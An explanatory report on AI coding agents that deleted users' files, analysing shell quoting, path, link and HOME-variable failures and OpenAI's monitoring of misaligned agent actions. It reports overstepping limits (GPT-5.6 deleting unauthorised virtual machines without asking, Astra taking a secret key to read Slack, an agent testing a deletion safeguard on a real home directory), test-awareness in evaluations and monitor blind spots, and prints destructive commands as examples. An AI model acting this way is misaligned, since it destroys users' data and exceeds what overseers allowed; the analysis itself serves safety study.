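In February 2026 a Reddit user reported losing the contents of an F: drive, including project files and Docker data. According to Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026), the user had asked GPT-5.3-Codex for a PowerShell script to remove Python's cache folders, which hold compiled code that Python can recreate. ITdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* says the developer ran the command, so this may not have been an agent acting on its own, but either way the fault was in the text the model wrote.

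The script passed the deletion to cmd's `rmdir` command and escaped the inner quotation marks with backslashes. Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, explains that PowerShell needs a backtick for this. The backslash stayed in the command as ordinary text, and cmd read it as a path. On Windows, a backslash by itself means the root of the current drive.

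A second report contains a command of the same shape. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user describes an agent that wanted to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma`. It ran:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""`

Bash would read everything between the outer quotation marks as a single string, with the quoted folder name inside it. PowerShell does not treat a backslash as an escape character, so it ends the string at the second quotation mark. The string is then `rmdir /s /q \`, with the folder name left outside. The option `/s` deletes everything below the target, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt.

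The disagreement comes down to two characters:

| Reader | Meaning of `\"` inside double quotation marks |
|---|---|
| JSON | A quotation mark |
| bash | A quotation mark |
| PowerShell | A backslash, then the end of the string |
| cmd | A backslash, then the end of the quoted part |

Bash and PowerShell therefore form a parser differential in the strict sense. Backslashes are also natural for a model to write, since they are correct in bash, in the JSON of its own tool calls and in many programming languages.

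The forum poster had a slightly different theory, that the folder name went missing and `rmdir` fell back on the current directory. The command ran for about 14 seconds before timing out, and almost everything in the workspace was gone. A deletion from the root of the drive should have reached other folders too, but the poster mentioned no losses outside the workspace, so the exact mechanism in this second case is uncertain. According to a reply on the forum, other users had reported similar behaviour and the team would investigate.

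Nesting is awkward even when all the shells are the same. In bash, a quotation mark inside one quoted string needs one backslash. If that string sits inside another, it needs three, because both the backslash and the quotation mark must be escaped. Whenever one level needs *b* backslashes, the next needs 2*b* + 1, so *n* levels need 2ⁿ − 1. One quotation mark at four levels therefore needs 15 backslashes, and an author who miscounts by one can end up with a different valid command.

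Herter and the forum post both recommend deleting files with PowerShell's own commands. This avoids cmd, so the inner quotation marks are no longer needed. Someone can still name the wrong folder, and Herter notes that short PowerShell commands can also erase a drive.

### What a program can check before a script runs

An approval prompt shows the command before the shell expands it, so the user has to work out mentally what will actually run. Docker cites an October 2025 report by the developer Mike Wolak, who lost every file he owned on a Linux system even though he had left Claude Code's permission prompts on.

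Even working out a script's grammatical structure is hard. The shell runs each complete command before it reads the next, and a command can define an alias, a word that the shell replaces with other text before parsing later lines. The structure of line ten may therefore depend on what happened when line nine ran. The Open Group acknowledges another ambiguity in the grammar, which is that text beginning with `$((` can introduce either a calculation or a command. Its standard requires the shell to try the calculation first. Morbig, a research parser from 2018, builds a script's syntax tree without running the script.

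To work out which files a script will delete, researchers need a precise definition of what every construct does, because a syntax tree alone does not show this. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) provides such a definition, called Smoosh, which also works as a shell, and compares it with seven existing shells. Smoosh can run with unknown values and represents the operating system separately, so a tool can explore what a command would do without accessing a disk.

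Most programmers use a simpler tool, ShellCheck, which looks for suspicious patterns in the text of a script. It had no pattern for the Steam fault in 2015 but gained one afterwards. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues tested it on two attempted repairs, which both compare Steam's directory with `/` before deleting. The first deletes only if they differ, and is safe. The second differs by one character, with `=` instead of `!=`, so it deletes only if the directory is the root. ShellCheck did not identify the first as safe or the second as certain to be wrong.

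The group later built a tool called SaSh that reasons about what a script does. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, describe how it handles the Steam script:

1. It gives `$0` an unknown value that stands for every possible path.
2. At the `cd` command it follows two branches, one where the command succeeds and one where it fails. In the failing branch, `STEAMROOT` is empty.
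3. At the `rm` command it looks up a description of what `rm` does and works out which paths each branch would delete.
4. It asks a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, whether an important directory could be among them.

On the full script of 450 lines, where 342 lines separate the assignment from the deletion, SaSh found the fault in 4.8 seconds.

The researchers then tried both tools on 61 faulty scripts with 116 documented bugs, including the three historical accidents above. SaSh found 115 bugs and ShellCheck found 42, even though the researchers credited ShellCheck with any related warning. SaSh gave no false alarms about the old bugs once the scripts had been repaired. The researchers also rewrote the 42 bugs ShellCheck had caught so that they looked different but did the same thing. SaSh still caught all of them, while ShellCheck caught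 none.

These scores somewhat overstate SaSh's performance, because its list of error types was drawn up after a study of the same scripts. Its results on unfamiliar code are more persuasive: it found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes. Maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes when the paper was written.

The only bug SaSh missed was in a Debian installation script. When a user asked the script to print a list of packages and named a target directory, it printed the list and then deleted the directory. Scripts are often supposed to delete a directory that the user names. The deletion was wrong here only because the option was meant for printing a list, and nothing in the code indicates that purpose.

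SaSh also misses some problems by design. Almost any script that deletes files would do damage on some oddly arranged computer, and a tool that warned about all of them would be useless. SaSh therefore assumes that commands succeed unless the script itself provides for failure, and it normally follows a loop for only three rounds. The 2025 paper had proposed guarantees covering every possible execution, but a script can pass SaSh without a warning and still be unsafe.

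SaSh also depends on its descriptions of other programs. *Caruca* (2025) notes that `rm` without options deletes a file but fails on a directory, so an analysis has to know what each option changes. SaSh's descriptions are handwritten, while *Caruca* presents a way to generate them automatically. If SaSh has no description of a program, it assumes that the program changes nothing. An agent that runs a project's own clean-up program could therefore delete anything without a warning. For cases that analysis can't settle in advance, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues suggest a monitor that watches the script as it runs and stops it just before a dangerous action.

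Deleting the home directory is the first example on SaSh's list of errors, so a check of this kind should catch both of Claude Code's tilde commands. It would probably let `rm -rf maps cache` through, since neither name is on any list of important directories. It also covers only Unix shells, so it would miss the PowerShell accidents.

SaSh must allow for every computer a script might run on, but a harness is about to run one command on one computer, so it can look up the current value of `HOME` and list the files that a pattern matches. In Ana's case, these checks would have revealed the missing `cache`. However, the results must still be true when the deletion happens, and the command itself can change `HOME` before then, as GPT-5.6's did.

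## Paths and variables whose meaning depends on context

An `rm` command can have correct spacing and quotation marks and still delete the wrong folder. The folder a path refers to can depend on the current working directory, any symbolic links along the path, and the values of any variables in it.

Let *R(p, s)* be the file or directory that the text *p* leads to when the machine is in state *s*. The state includes the working directory, the variables, the links and the folders that currently exist. The agent chooses *p* while assuming some state *s′*. The command acts on the wrong thing when

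*R(p, s) ≠ R(p, s′)*.

Sometimes the agent's assumption was wrong from the start, and sometimes the state changed after the agent last looked. Six accidents from July 2025 to September 2026 involved a mismatch of this kind, or probably did:

| Accident | Intended target | Actual target | What separated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | A misplaced backup | The user's profile folder | Windows and a Unix-style shell write the same folder differently |
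| Claude Code, September 2026 | A test copy of a project | The test copy and the live files | 614 folders in the copy were links |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | A project's cache folder | All of drive D | The path stopped at the root of the drive |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | A temporary directory | The user's home directory | The path or variable still led to the real home |
| Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026 | None, since a safety script should have refused | The user's home directory | The script's check failed, perhaps because of a reused variable name |
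| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A new folder for the user's files | Possibly one file name for all of them | The folder did not exist |

Most of the evidence comes from users' posts and from journalists' readings of them, so the losses are more certain than the mechanisms.

### The working directory

Suppose Ana's agent wants to empty a folder of temporary files inside the atlas project:

```
cd build
rm -rf *
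```

If `build` exists, the second line empties it. If it doesn't, `cd` prints an error and leaves the shell where it was, so the second line deletes everything in the atlas folder except hidden files. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes this as an old hazard of shell scripts, which by default keep running after an error.

One easy repair is to write `cd build && rm -rf *`, which runs the deletion only if the change of directory succeeds. Another is to write `rm -rf build/*`, which names the folder in the deletion itself, so the command deletes nothing if `build` is missing.

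An agent can also lose track of the working directory even when every command succeeds. In Claude Code, for instance, a `cd` to a scratch folder outside the approved directories doesn't carry over to the next tool call. An agent might see no error and run `rm -rf *` in that next call, which would delete files in whichever directory the harness had returned to, most likely the project.

An absolute path starts from the root, so it does not depend on the working directory. The agent and the program must still use the same path format.

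### One folder in two notations

Windows writes the location of a user's files as `C:\Users\ana`. Many developers on Windows also use Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, which writes the same location as `/c/Users/ana`.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a developer who asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a system. The model made the backup, concluded that it had put it in the wrong directory, and tried to delete that copy. It ran `rm -rf` on a path that began with `/c/Users/` and ended with the user's name. This deleted the user's Windows profile folder, which holds their documents, desktop and settings, and Claude then apologised for a "typo".

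The path was typed correctly and enclosed in quotation marks. According to Tom's Hardware, the model seems to have wrongly treated the Unix form of the path as a temporary backup because it did not match the Windows form, `C:\Users\`. This explanation is a journalist's interpretation of a Reddit post, which also says that the whole drive was lost, although the command names only the profile folder.

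If the interpretation is right, the model's suspicion was less foolish than it sounds, because the same text really can refer to a stray folder:

| Program that reads the path | Meaning of `/c/Users/ana` |
|---|---|
| Git Bash | `C:\Users\ana` |
| An ordinary Windows program, with C as the current drive | `C:\c\Users\ana` |
| Linux running inside Windows | A folder `c` at the root of the Linux file system, which normally doesn't exist |

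Git Bash translates such a path when it passes it to a Windows program as an argument, but it can't translate a path inside a script that the program reads. A backup script written in Python, for example, could take `/c/Users/ana/backup` literally and create a new folder called `c` on the drive. An agent that later noticed the misplaced backup would be right to remove it, but in Git Bash the path to that copy would be `/c/c/Users/ana/backup`. If the agent used the path from the script, it would delete the original instead. Nothing in the report of the Opus 5 accident indicates that this happened.

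In bash, the test `-ef` checks whether two paths lead to the same file or directory by comparing their identification numbers on disk. Running it on the supposed backup and the profile folder should have shown that they were one directory. Comparing the paths as text would not have helped, because they look different.

### The root of a drive

In late 2025 a photographer and graphic designer was using Google's Antigravity to build a program for rating photos and sorting them into folders. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the user asked the agent to clear the project's cache. The agent ran this command:

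`rmdir /s /q d:\`

The command targeted the root of drive D, so it deleted everything on the drive. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) gives `.vite` as an example of the folder the agent should have deleted. Vite, a web development tool, stores files there that it can regenerate. Recovery software failed to restore most of the user's photos and other media.

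A path that loses its end is usually still valid and leads to a folder that contains the original target, which makes this kind of error especially destructive. `d:\photos\selector\.vite` can shrink to `d:\photos\selector`, `d:\photos` or `d:\`, and deleting each of these removes more than deleting the one before. A misspelt folder name, by contrast, usually matches no existing folder. Even the last backslash matters on Windows, because `d:` without it means the current directory on drive D.

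It is unclear how the path became so short. How-To Geek mentions a "path parsing error", but that explanation comes from the agent's own review of its logs. A log can show which command ran, but the model wrote its account of why afterward, and that account may be plausible without being true.

An unquoted space in a folder name seems an unlikely cause. The shell would have cut the path at the space, which would leave only `d:\` if the top-level folder's name began with a space, and few people have such a folder. The model could have typed a stray space after `d:\`, as the author of the Bumblebee installer did after `/usr`. A variable that should have held the rest of the path could have been empty, or the model could have written `d:\` outright.

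The two accounts also differ on whether Antigravity was in Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking the user to confirm them. TechRadar says it was, while How-To Geek says it may have been, because a commenter could reproduce the behaviour only in that mode.

A post in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a similar loss on drive C. The user had told Codex, running GPT-5.4, to delete unnecessary files in a project directory, and noticed the problem only when error messages appeared about files it had no permission to delete. By then Codex had deleted 700 GB. The post doesn't include the command, but the user had to repair Windows afterwards, which suggests that the deletion started at the root of the drive and not in the user's own folders.

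### Links that lead out of the folder

A correct absolute path can still lead somewhere unexpected if there is a link on the way. Suppose the atlas has a large set of background images, and Ana moves them to another disk, at `/mnt/big/tiles`. In the atlas folder she leaves a symbolic link called `tiles` so that the software can still find them. These two commands look almost the same:

| Command | What disappears |
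|---|---|
| `rm -rf tiles` | The link, but none of the images |
| `rm -rf tiles/*` | The images on the other disk |

In the first command, the link is the last part of the path, and `rm` removes a link without following it. In the second, the shell replaces the pattern with names such as `tiles/coast.png`. The link is no longer the last part of each path, so the operating system follows it to reach each file.

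Links also affect `..`, which stands for the parent directory. If an agent enters the folder with `cd tiles` and then runs `pwd`, bash prints `/home/ana/atlas/tiles`, because it tracks the path used to get there. The command `cd ..` leads back to the atlas. But `rm -rf ../old` deletes `/mnt/big/old` instead of the `old` folder in the atlas, because the shell passes `../old` on unchanged and the operating system starts from the directory's real location. An agent that checked its working directory first would be misled about which folder the command would delete.

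Windows has a similar link called a junction, which connects one directory to another on the same computer. In September 2026, a Claude Code clean-up followed junctions into a developer's live files. The fullest account is in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechRadar's report. The developer wanted the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock option prices. The agent was to copy the files it needed, apply and test the repairs on the copies, and leave the originals alone.

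The first ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test environment, which the developer called the "mirror", that contained 614 junctions pointing to the working files. When the agent cleared out the old mirror, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files. Only about 7,300 of them were supposed to be deleted, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project.

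Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, puts the deletion time at just over 100 seconds, or roughly 500 files a second. Someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost thousands of files.

To delete a folder and everything in it, a program has to work through the entries one by one:

1. If the entry is a link, remove the link and go no further.
2. If the entry is a directory, apply the same steps to everything inside it, then remove the directory.
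3. Otherwise, delete the file.

The order of the checks matters on Windows because the system marks a junction as both a directory and a link. A program that first checks whether an entry is a directory will therefore enter the junction. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent made this error, treating the junctions as real folders. Neither that article nor InternetUA names the deletion command, so the agent may have written a faulty routine of its own or called a program that follows junctions.

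The same command would have been harmless on a mirror made of ordinary copies. That may be why the earlier jobs didn't reveal the danger, though it isn't clear from the accounts whether those jobs also deleted folders containing junctions.

The developer had been using Git, a program that records the history of a project's files. Git keeps a list of file names, called the index, separately from the stored contents. The deletion left the index but erased most of the contents, so Git could still list thousands of files it could not restore. Commenters on Reddit pointed out that a copy on a remote server would have been safe. A local history protects against a bad edit, but it is on the same disk as the project, so the same deletion can erase both.

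An agent could check for links before deleting anything, but this works only if no other program replaces a folder with a link between the check and the deletion. Some interfaces avoid this problem by keeping one directory open and rejecting any path that leads outside it.

### A home directory under a temporary name

Many programs use the `HOME` variable to find the home directory, where they keep their settings. A programmer can test such a program without disturbing its real settings by temporarily setting `HOME` to an empty folder, which makes the program behave as though newly installed. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 used `HOME` for a temporary directory before it deleted users' real home directories. This testing practice may be why the model chose `HOME`.

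Whether the new value is in force at the time of the deletion depends on where the agent sets it. Suppose an agent on Ana's machine sets `HOME` to `/tmp/scratch` and later deletes `"$HOME"`:

| Where the agent sets `HOME` | What the deletion targets |
|---|---|
| On an earlier line in the same shell | `/tmp/scratch` |
| At the start of the deletion command itself | `/home/ana` |
| Inside parentheses, with the deletion after them | `/home/ana` |
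| In an earlier tool call, if the harness starts a new shell for each call | `/home/ana` |

The second row surprises even experienced programmers. A shell lets the user put a variable's new value in front of a command, and the value then applies to that command only. But the shell replaces `$HOME` in the arguments before the new value takes effect. A harmless command shows this:

`HOME=/tmp/scratch echo "$HOME"`

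It prints `/home/ana`. `echo` receives the new value of `HOME`, but by then its argument already contains the old one. In the third row, the parentheses make the shell run the commands inside them in a separate copy of itself, so the change is lost when that copy exits.

Sottiaux's short explanation fits any of the last three rows. It also fits a case in which the model wrote out the wrong path instead of using the variable, and *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database has some evidence for this. On 10 July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up. A sub-agent (a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job) had been reviewing the work. It reportedly "misexpanded" `$HOME` and ran `rm -rf` on the full path of his home directory.

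If the sub-agent wrote that full path in the command, the shell had no variable to replace, so the mistaken substitution happened in the model's text. A sub-agent also has more opportunity to make this mistake, because it could learn from its instructions that `HOME` is a scratch folder while running in a shell where `HOME` still has its usual value.

Press reports confused the variable with the directory it names. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says at one point that the model accidentally clears the variable, which would not delete any files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* calls `HOME` a temporary directory variable. Sottiaux's own wording is easy to misread, since he wrote that the model "mistakenly deletes $HOME", meaning the directory.

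A new variable name for the scratch folder would have made most of these mistakes harmless. If the agent had called the variable `SCRATCH`, the mistakes in the last three rows would have left it empty, and `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"` would have deleted nothing. `HOME` is dangerous because it always has an old value, which points to the user's most important files. A new name isn't complete protection, because an empty variable followed by `/*` produces the command that wiped Steam users' files. OpenAI had patched the fault in Codex by 20 August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

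### The safe-delete script

Six days after that report, a different agent deleted a home directory while testing a protection against this kind of loss. Guillemot (2026), a developer, described the incident in a series of posts. His agents had been filling `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files, with gigabytes of data, so he asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and to clear it automatically.

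An agent might stay open for a week and still need its files, so Fable wrote a script to detect active agents. Guillemot told it the script seemed over-complicated. Fable then started a critical review of the script's design, though he had not asked for one. The review twice set off Anthropic's safety classifier, an automatic check on the model's work, and each time the harness switched to an older model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8.

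Opus 4.8 raised the sensible concern that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could lead the clean-up to data stored elsewhere. It wrote a script meant to delete files in `/tmp` and reject everything else. To prove that the script would reject other paths, it ran the script on Guillemot's home directory, and the script deleted the directory.

Guillemot emphasizes this test, in which, by his account, the agent ran a dangerous command on real data to find out whether an untested safeguard worked. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* focuses more on the program, and its headline attributes the deletion to a "fatal variable collision", where two parts of a program use the same variable name for different purposes and one overwrites the other's value. The article also suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, but nothing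 in Guillemot's posts shows that a newer one would have chosen a safer test.

The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns why the agent aimed at the home directory and the other why the script didn't refuse. An invented script shows how a collision could defeat the check:

```
base=/tmp        # the only place where deletion is allowed
base="$HOME"     # the folder to use in the test
```

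The second line was meant to store the test's target, but its variable name happened to be in use already. When the script now checks whether the target is inside `base`, it compares the home directory with itself and approves the deletion.

A script with this fault would also refuse to delete anything in `/tmp`, which fits Guillemot's remark that `/tmp` was the one thing his script had been unable to delete. But `/tmp` is outside the home directory, so deleting the home directory would leave it intact whatever the fault was.

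In either case, the test didn't need to use the real home directory. The script was supposed to refuse anything outside `/tmp`, and a new folder elsewhere containing one worthless file would have tested that rule just as well without the risk. Much of Guillemot's work was also on GitHub, and Codex later pieced together other files from fragments on the disk. Tom's Hardware puts the loss at about a week's work.

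### A folder that did not exist

The Unix command `mv` both moves files and renames them, and it decides which to do by looking at the disk. Suppose Ana's agent wants to put two maps into a folder called `archive`:

| Command | If `archive` is a folder | If nothing called `archive` exists |
|---|---|---|
| `mv coast.png archive` | Moves the coast map into the folder | Renames the coast map to `archive` |
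| `mv rivers.png archive` | Moves the rivers map into the folder | Renames the rivers map to `archive`, replacing the coast map |

If the agent moved a hundred maps in this way, the last would remain under the name `archive` and the other ninety-nine would be gone. `mv` would normally print nothing. None of the commands looks like a deletion, so a filter that checks for `rm` would not flag them.

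Many people believe something similar happened in July 2025 to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware. According to a Mashable report quoted by Slashdot, he was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and asked it to move the files from some earlier experiments to a new folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. When he couldn't find the folder, the agent searched several times, then told him that the command to create it had "likely failed silently" and that his files were lost. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page likewise says that the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and that the moves overwrote all but one file.

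That summary follows Gupta's own analysis. He was using Windows, and the agent had run this command:

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

In his view, Windows gave each file in turn the name of the missing folder, so each replaced the one before. He added that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

Programmers disputed his claim in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. Several pointed out that the Microsoft manual page he cited doesn't describe this behaviour. One wrote that `move` stops with an error when given several files and a destination that doesn't exist. Another wrote that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. They can't both be right about the same version of the command, but either way the files wouldn't overwrite one another. One reader ran the equivalent `mv`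 command on Linux with three files, and it failed.

People also disagreed about whether Windows would have overwritten files without prompting for confirmation. `move` normally prompts when a person types the command, but not when it runs from a script file, and a harness might run commands that way.

The best objection is that a reader who went through the agent's output found no file called `anuraag_xyz project`. If each file had replaced the one before it, one file with that name would have remained on the desktop. Mashable says that the last file survived, but it attributes this to Gupta's post, so its report isn't independent evidence.

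The same reader noticed that `move *` moves only files and leaves subfolders behind. That would explain why the agent unexpectedly found folders still in place and then tried to move them separately, but not where the files went. Others suspected Gemini CLI's own restrictions, since the new folder was to be outside the project directory where the agent was allowed to work. This could be why the folder was never created, though it is harder to see why the moves would then have removed anything.

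Overwriting is a real danger when an agent moves files with separate commands, as in Ana's example, but it is doubtful that it explains Gupta's loss. The failure to create the folder is a more plausible cause, although that explanation also began as the agent's guess.

A slash after the folder name would protect Ana's maps. The command `mv coast.png archive/` can only move the file into a folder, and if the folder is missing, `mv` reports an error and leaves the map where it is. A reader in the Gupta discussion showed that a final backslash has the same effect on Windows. Another recommended the `-t` option of the Linux command, which always treats the name after it as a directory.

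The agent could also have checked whether its first command worked. A program returns a number called the exit status when it finishes, which is zero if it succeeded. An agent can use this number only if the harness passes it on. One participant in the discussion had seen a coding agent that was unaware when terminal commands failed.

A failed `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, is hard to interpret. It can fail because the agent lacks permission to create the folder, in which case the agent shouldn't move any files into it, or because the folder already exists, in which case moving them is safe. An agent that has often seen the harmless error may learn to ignore both. On Linux, `mkdir -p` treats an existing folder as a success, so the agent shouldn't move the files if the command returns any error.

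## Telling an interface fault from overreach and from plain error

Ana's agent meant the right folder, and her maps disappeared because of the way the shell split the command. In other accidents the agent had the wrong folder in mind from the start, and a better shell would have deleted it just as thoroughly. Anyone deciding whether to change the interface, the model or the agent's permissions needs to know which of these happened. Three tests help:

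1. The target test: did the effect fall on something the agent did not mean to touch? Imagine stopping the command just before it runs and showing the agent a full list of what is about to go. If it would object, the answer is yes.
2. The reading test: did two components give the same text different meanings? The model that wrote the text counts as a component here, as long as someone can state the rule it seems to have followed.
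3. The structured-tool test: would the same intention have had the right effect through a structured interface, which takes separate, typed arguments instead of a single command string?

The structured-tool test used here compares the command interface with a general deletion tool that takes the full path of one item as literal text, deletes that item, and removes links without following them. The agent can give it any path. A more restricted tool would make the test misleading. For example, a tool that could delete only thumbnails would have prevented nearly every accident so far, including those where the agent badly misjudged the situation.

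Five invented variations on Ana's accident show how the answers combine:

| What the agent does | Unintended target? | Two readings? | Structured tool would help? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means `maps cache`, writes `rm -rf maps cache` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interface fault |
| Means the contents of `build`, runs `rm -rf *` after `cd build` has failed | Yes | No | Yes | Interface fault, through context dependence |
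| Means `maps cache`, writes `rm -rf maps` | Yes | No | No | Plain error |
| Believes `maps` holds the thumbnails, writes `rm -rf maps` | No | No | No | Plain error |
| Decides that the hand-drawn maps take up too much room, and deletes them too | No | No | No | Overreach |

The last two rows have the same answers, so telling them apart requires also asking whether the deletion would have been what Ana asked for if everything the agent believed had been true. The answer is yes for an agent that mistook `maps` for the thumbnail folder, because it was trying to do what she wanted, and no for one that deleted it to free up disk space.

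### Slips, mistakes and modes

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman makes a similar distinction between two kinds of human error: slips, where someone has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, and mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. A cook who reaches for the sugar and picks up the salt has made a slip, while one who wrongly believes the recipe calls for salt has made a mistake.

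In these terms, running `rm -rf maps cache` is a slip, and acting on the false belief that `maps` holds thumbnails is a mistake. Overreach fits neither category well, because the agent's only error may be about what it is allowed to do. The psychologist James Reason used a separate term, "violation", for deliberately breaking a rule.

Norman attributed many slips to lapses of attention and to habits that override the intended action. Nobody has shown that language models slip for the same reasons, so the comparison covers only how the effect came to differ from the aim.

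A mode error is a kind of slip that fits the agents' accidents especially well. It can happen when an action's effect depends on the device's state. The user acts as though the device were in one state when it is in another, like someone typing a password with caps lock on. Text editors that use the same keys for typing and for commands are a classic source.

A shell has many modes in this sense. The agent that wrote `\"` in PowerShell, where it ends a string, was following the rules of bash. The current directory and the value of `HOME` are modes too. A person at a terminal can usually see the current directory in the prompt, but in Codex, the message that names the shell and the working directory may be hundreds of tool calls back.

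Norman advised designers to avoid modes where possible, to mark any remaining modes clearly, and to choose commands so that one given in the wrong mode does no harm. Calling a temporary folder `SCRATCH` instead of `HOME` follows the last of these.

People tend to notice their slips sooner than their mistakes, because a slip produces a result they didn't intend, whereas a mistake goes to plan. But they have to see the result to notice the slip, and `rm` normally prints nothing.

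### Deleting exactly what it meant to delete

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, describes a clear case of overreach. A user inside OpenAI had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which the report calls machines 1, 2 and 3. The model did not find those names in the one namespace it searched, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed worktrees, which are working copies of a project's files. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected.

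The answer to all three tests is no. The model would not have objected to a list showing machines 5, 6 and 7, because it had chosen them itself. Nothing in the description suggests that any component misread a name, and a structured tool with a separate field for each machine would also have accepted the substitutes. The interface worked better here than `rm -f` did in Ana's folder, because the model found out that the names were missing before it did any damage.

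Some doubt remains because the description comes from an automated monitor's summary, which doesn't give the model's reason for choosing those three machines. The model may have thought the user had misnumbered them, which would make this partly a mistake. Even so, it knew the names were different and could have asked the user.

OpenAI's monitor grades misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not observed one in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI includes the virtual machines in the examples after the level 3 results without printing a grade for them, but they fit the definition of level 3.

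To compare two models, OpenAI takes real internal coding conversations, cuts them off at a certain point, and has each model write the next turn. Another model simulates the tools' responses. In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI suspects that the newer model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause. More generally, it finds that coding agents misbehave when they are too eager to finish, and when they assume that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it.

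The published rates need careful handling:

| Report | Model | Tasks with a flag at level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.01% |
| GPT-6, first comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 of 54,218 (0.135%) |
| GPT-6, first comparison | GPT-6 Astra | 34 of 54,218 (0.063%) |
| GPT-6, second comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 of 50,319 (0.131%) |
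| GPT-6, second comparison | GPT-6 Sol | 42 of 50,319 (0.083%) |

The April figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the rest from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also covers the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI changed its severity levels between the reports and later widened the monitor from 6 categories of misbehaviour to 11, so only figures from the same comparison can be measured against each other. Dividing 0.135 by 0.01, for example, doesn't show that GPT-5.6 was more than thirteen times worse than GPT-5.5. Where the models were compared directly, both GPT-6 models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

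Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%, which could have made Astra behave better than usual. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Level 3 also covers uploading private data and switching off monitoring, so none of these figures is a rate of destructive actions. OpenAI's four examples of Astra's level 3 behaviour all concern access or safeguards. In one, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service to read Slack messages.

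The method is also better suited to catching overreach than slips, because the monitor judges misalignment from the model's reasoning. A model that swaps one machine for another will often reason about the swap, but Ana's agent would have reasoned that it was clearing the cache, and the monitor would have found nothing wrong.

A slip might not fit any of the monitor's categories. OpenAI tested how the monitor handles unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of known level 3 cases as at least level 2, but it rated fewer than half of them level 3.

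### What the destructive-action evaluations measure

OpenAI has a separate test called "avoid data-destructive actions". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) introduces it by warning that instructions as simple as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous commands such as `rm -rf`, but the test covers a narrower problem. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the job. Suppose Ana corrects a place name while an agent is working on the same file. The agent doesn't recognise the change, takes it for an error and restores the old version.

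OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The evaluation measures whether a model preserves such edits and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for the next model, and a new prompt in Codex that instructs the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

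| Model | Avoidance score (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 |

GPT-5.5 has two scores because OpenAI retests recent versions of older models for each report. The drop at GPT-5.6 may partly reflect a change in method. OpenAI had evaluated and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

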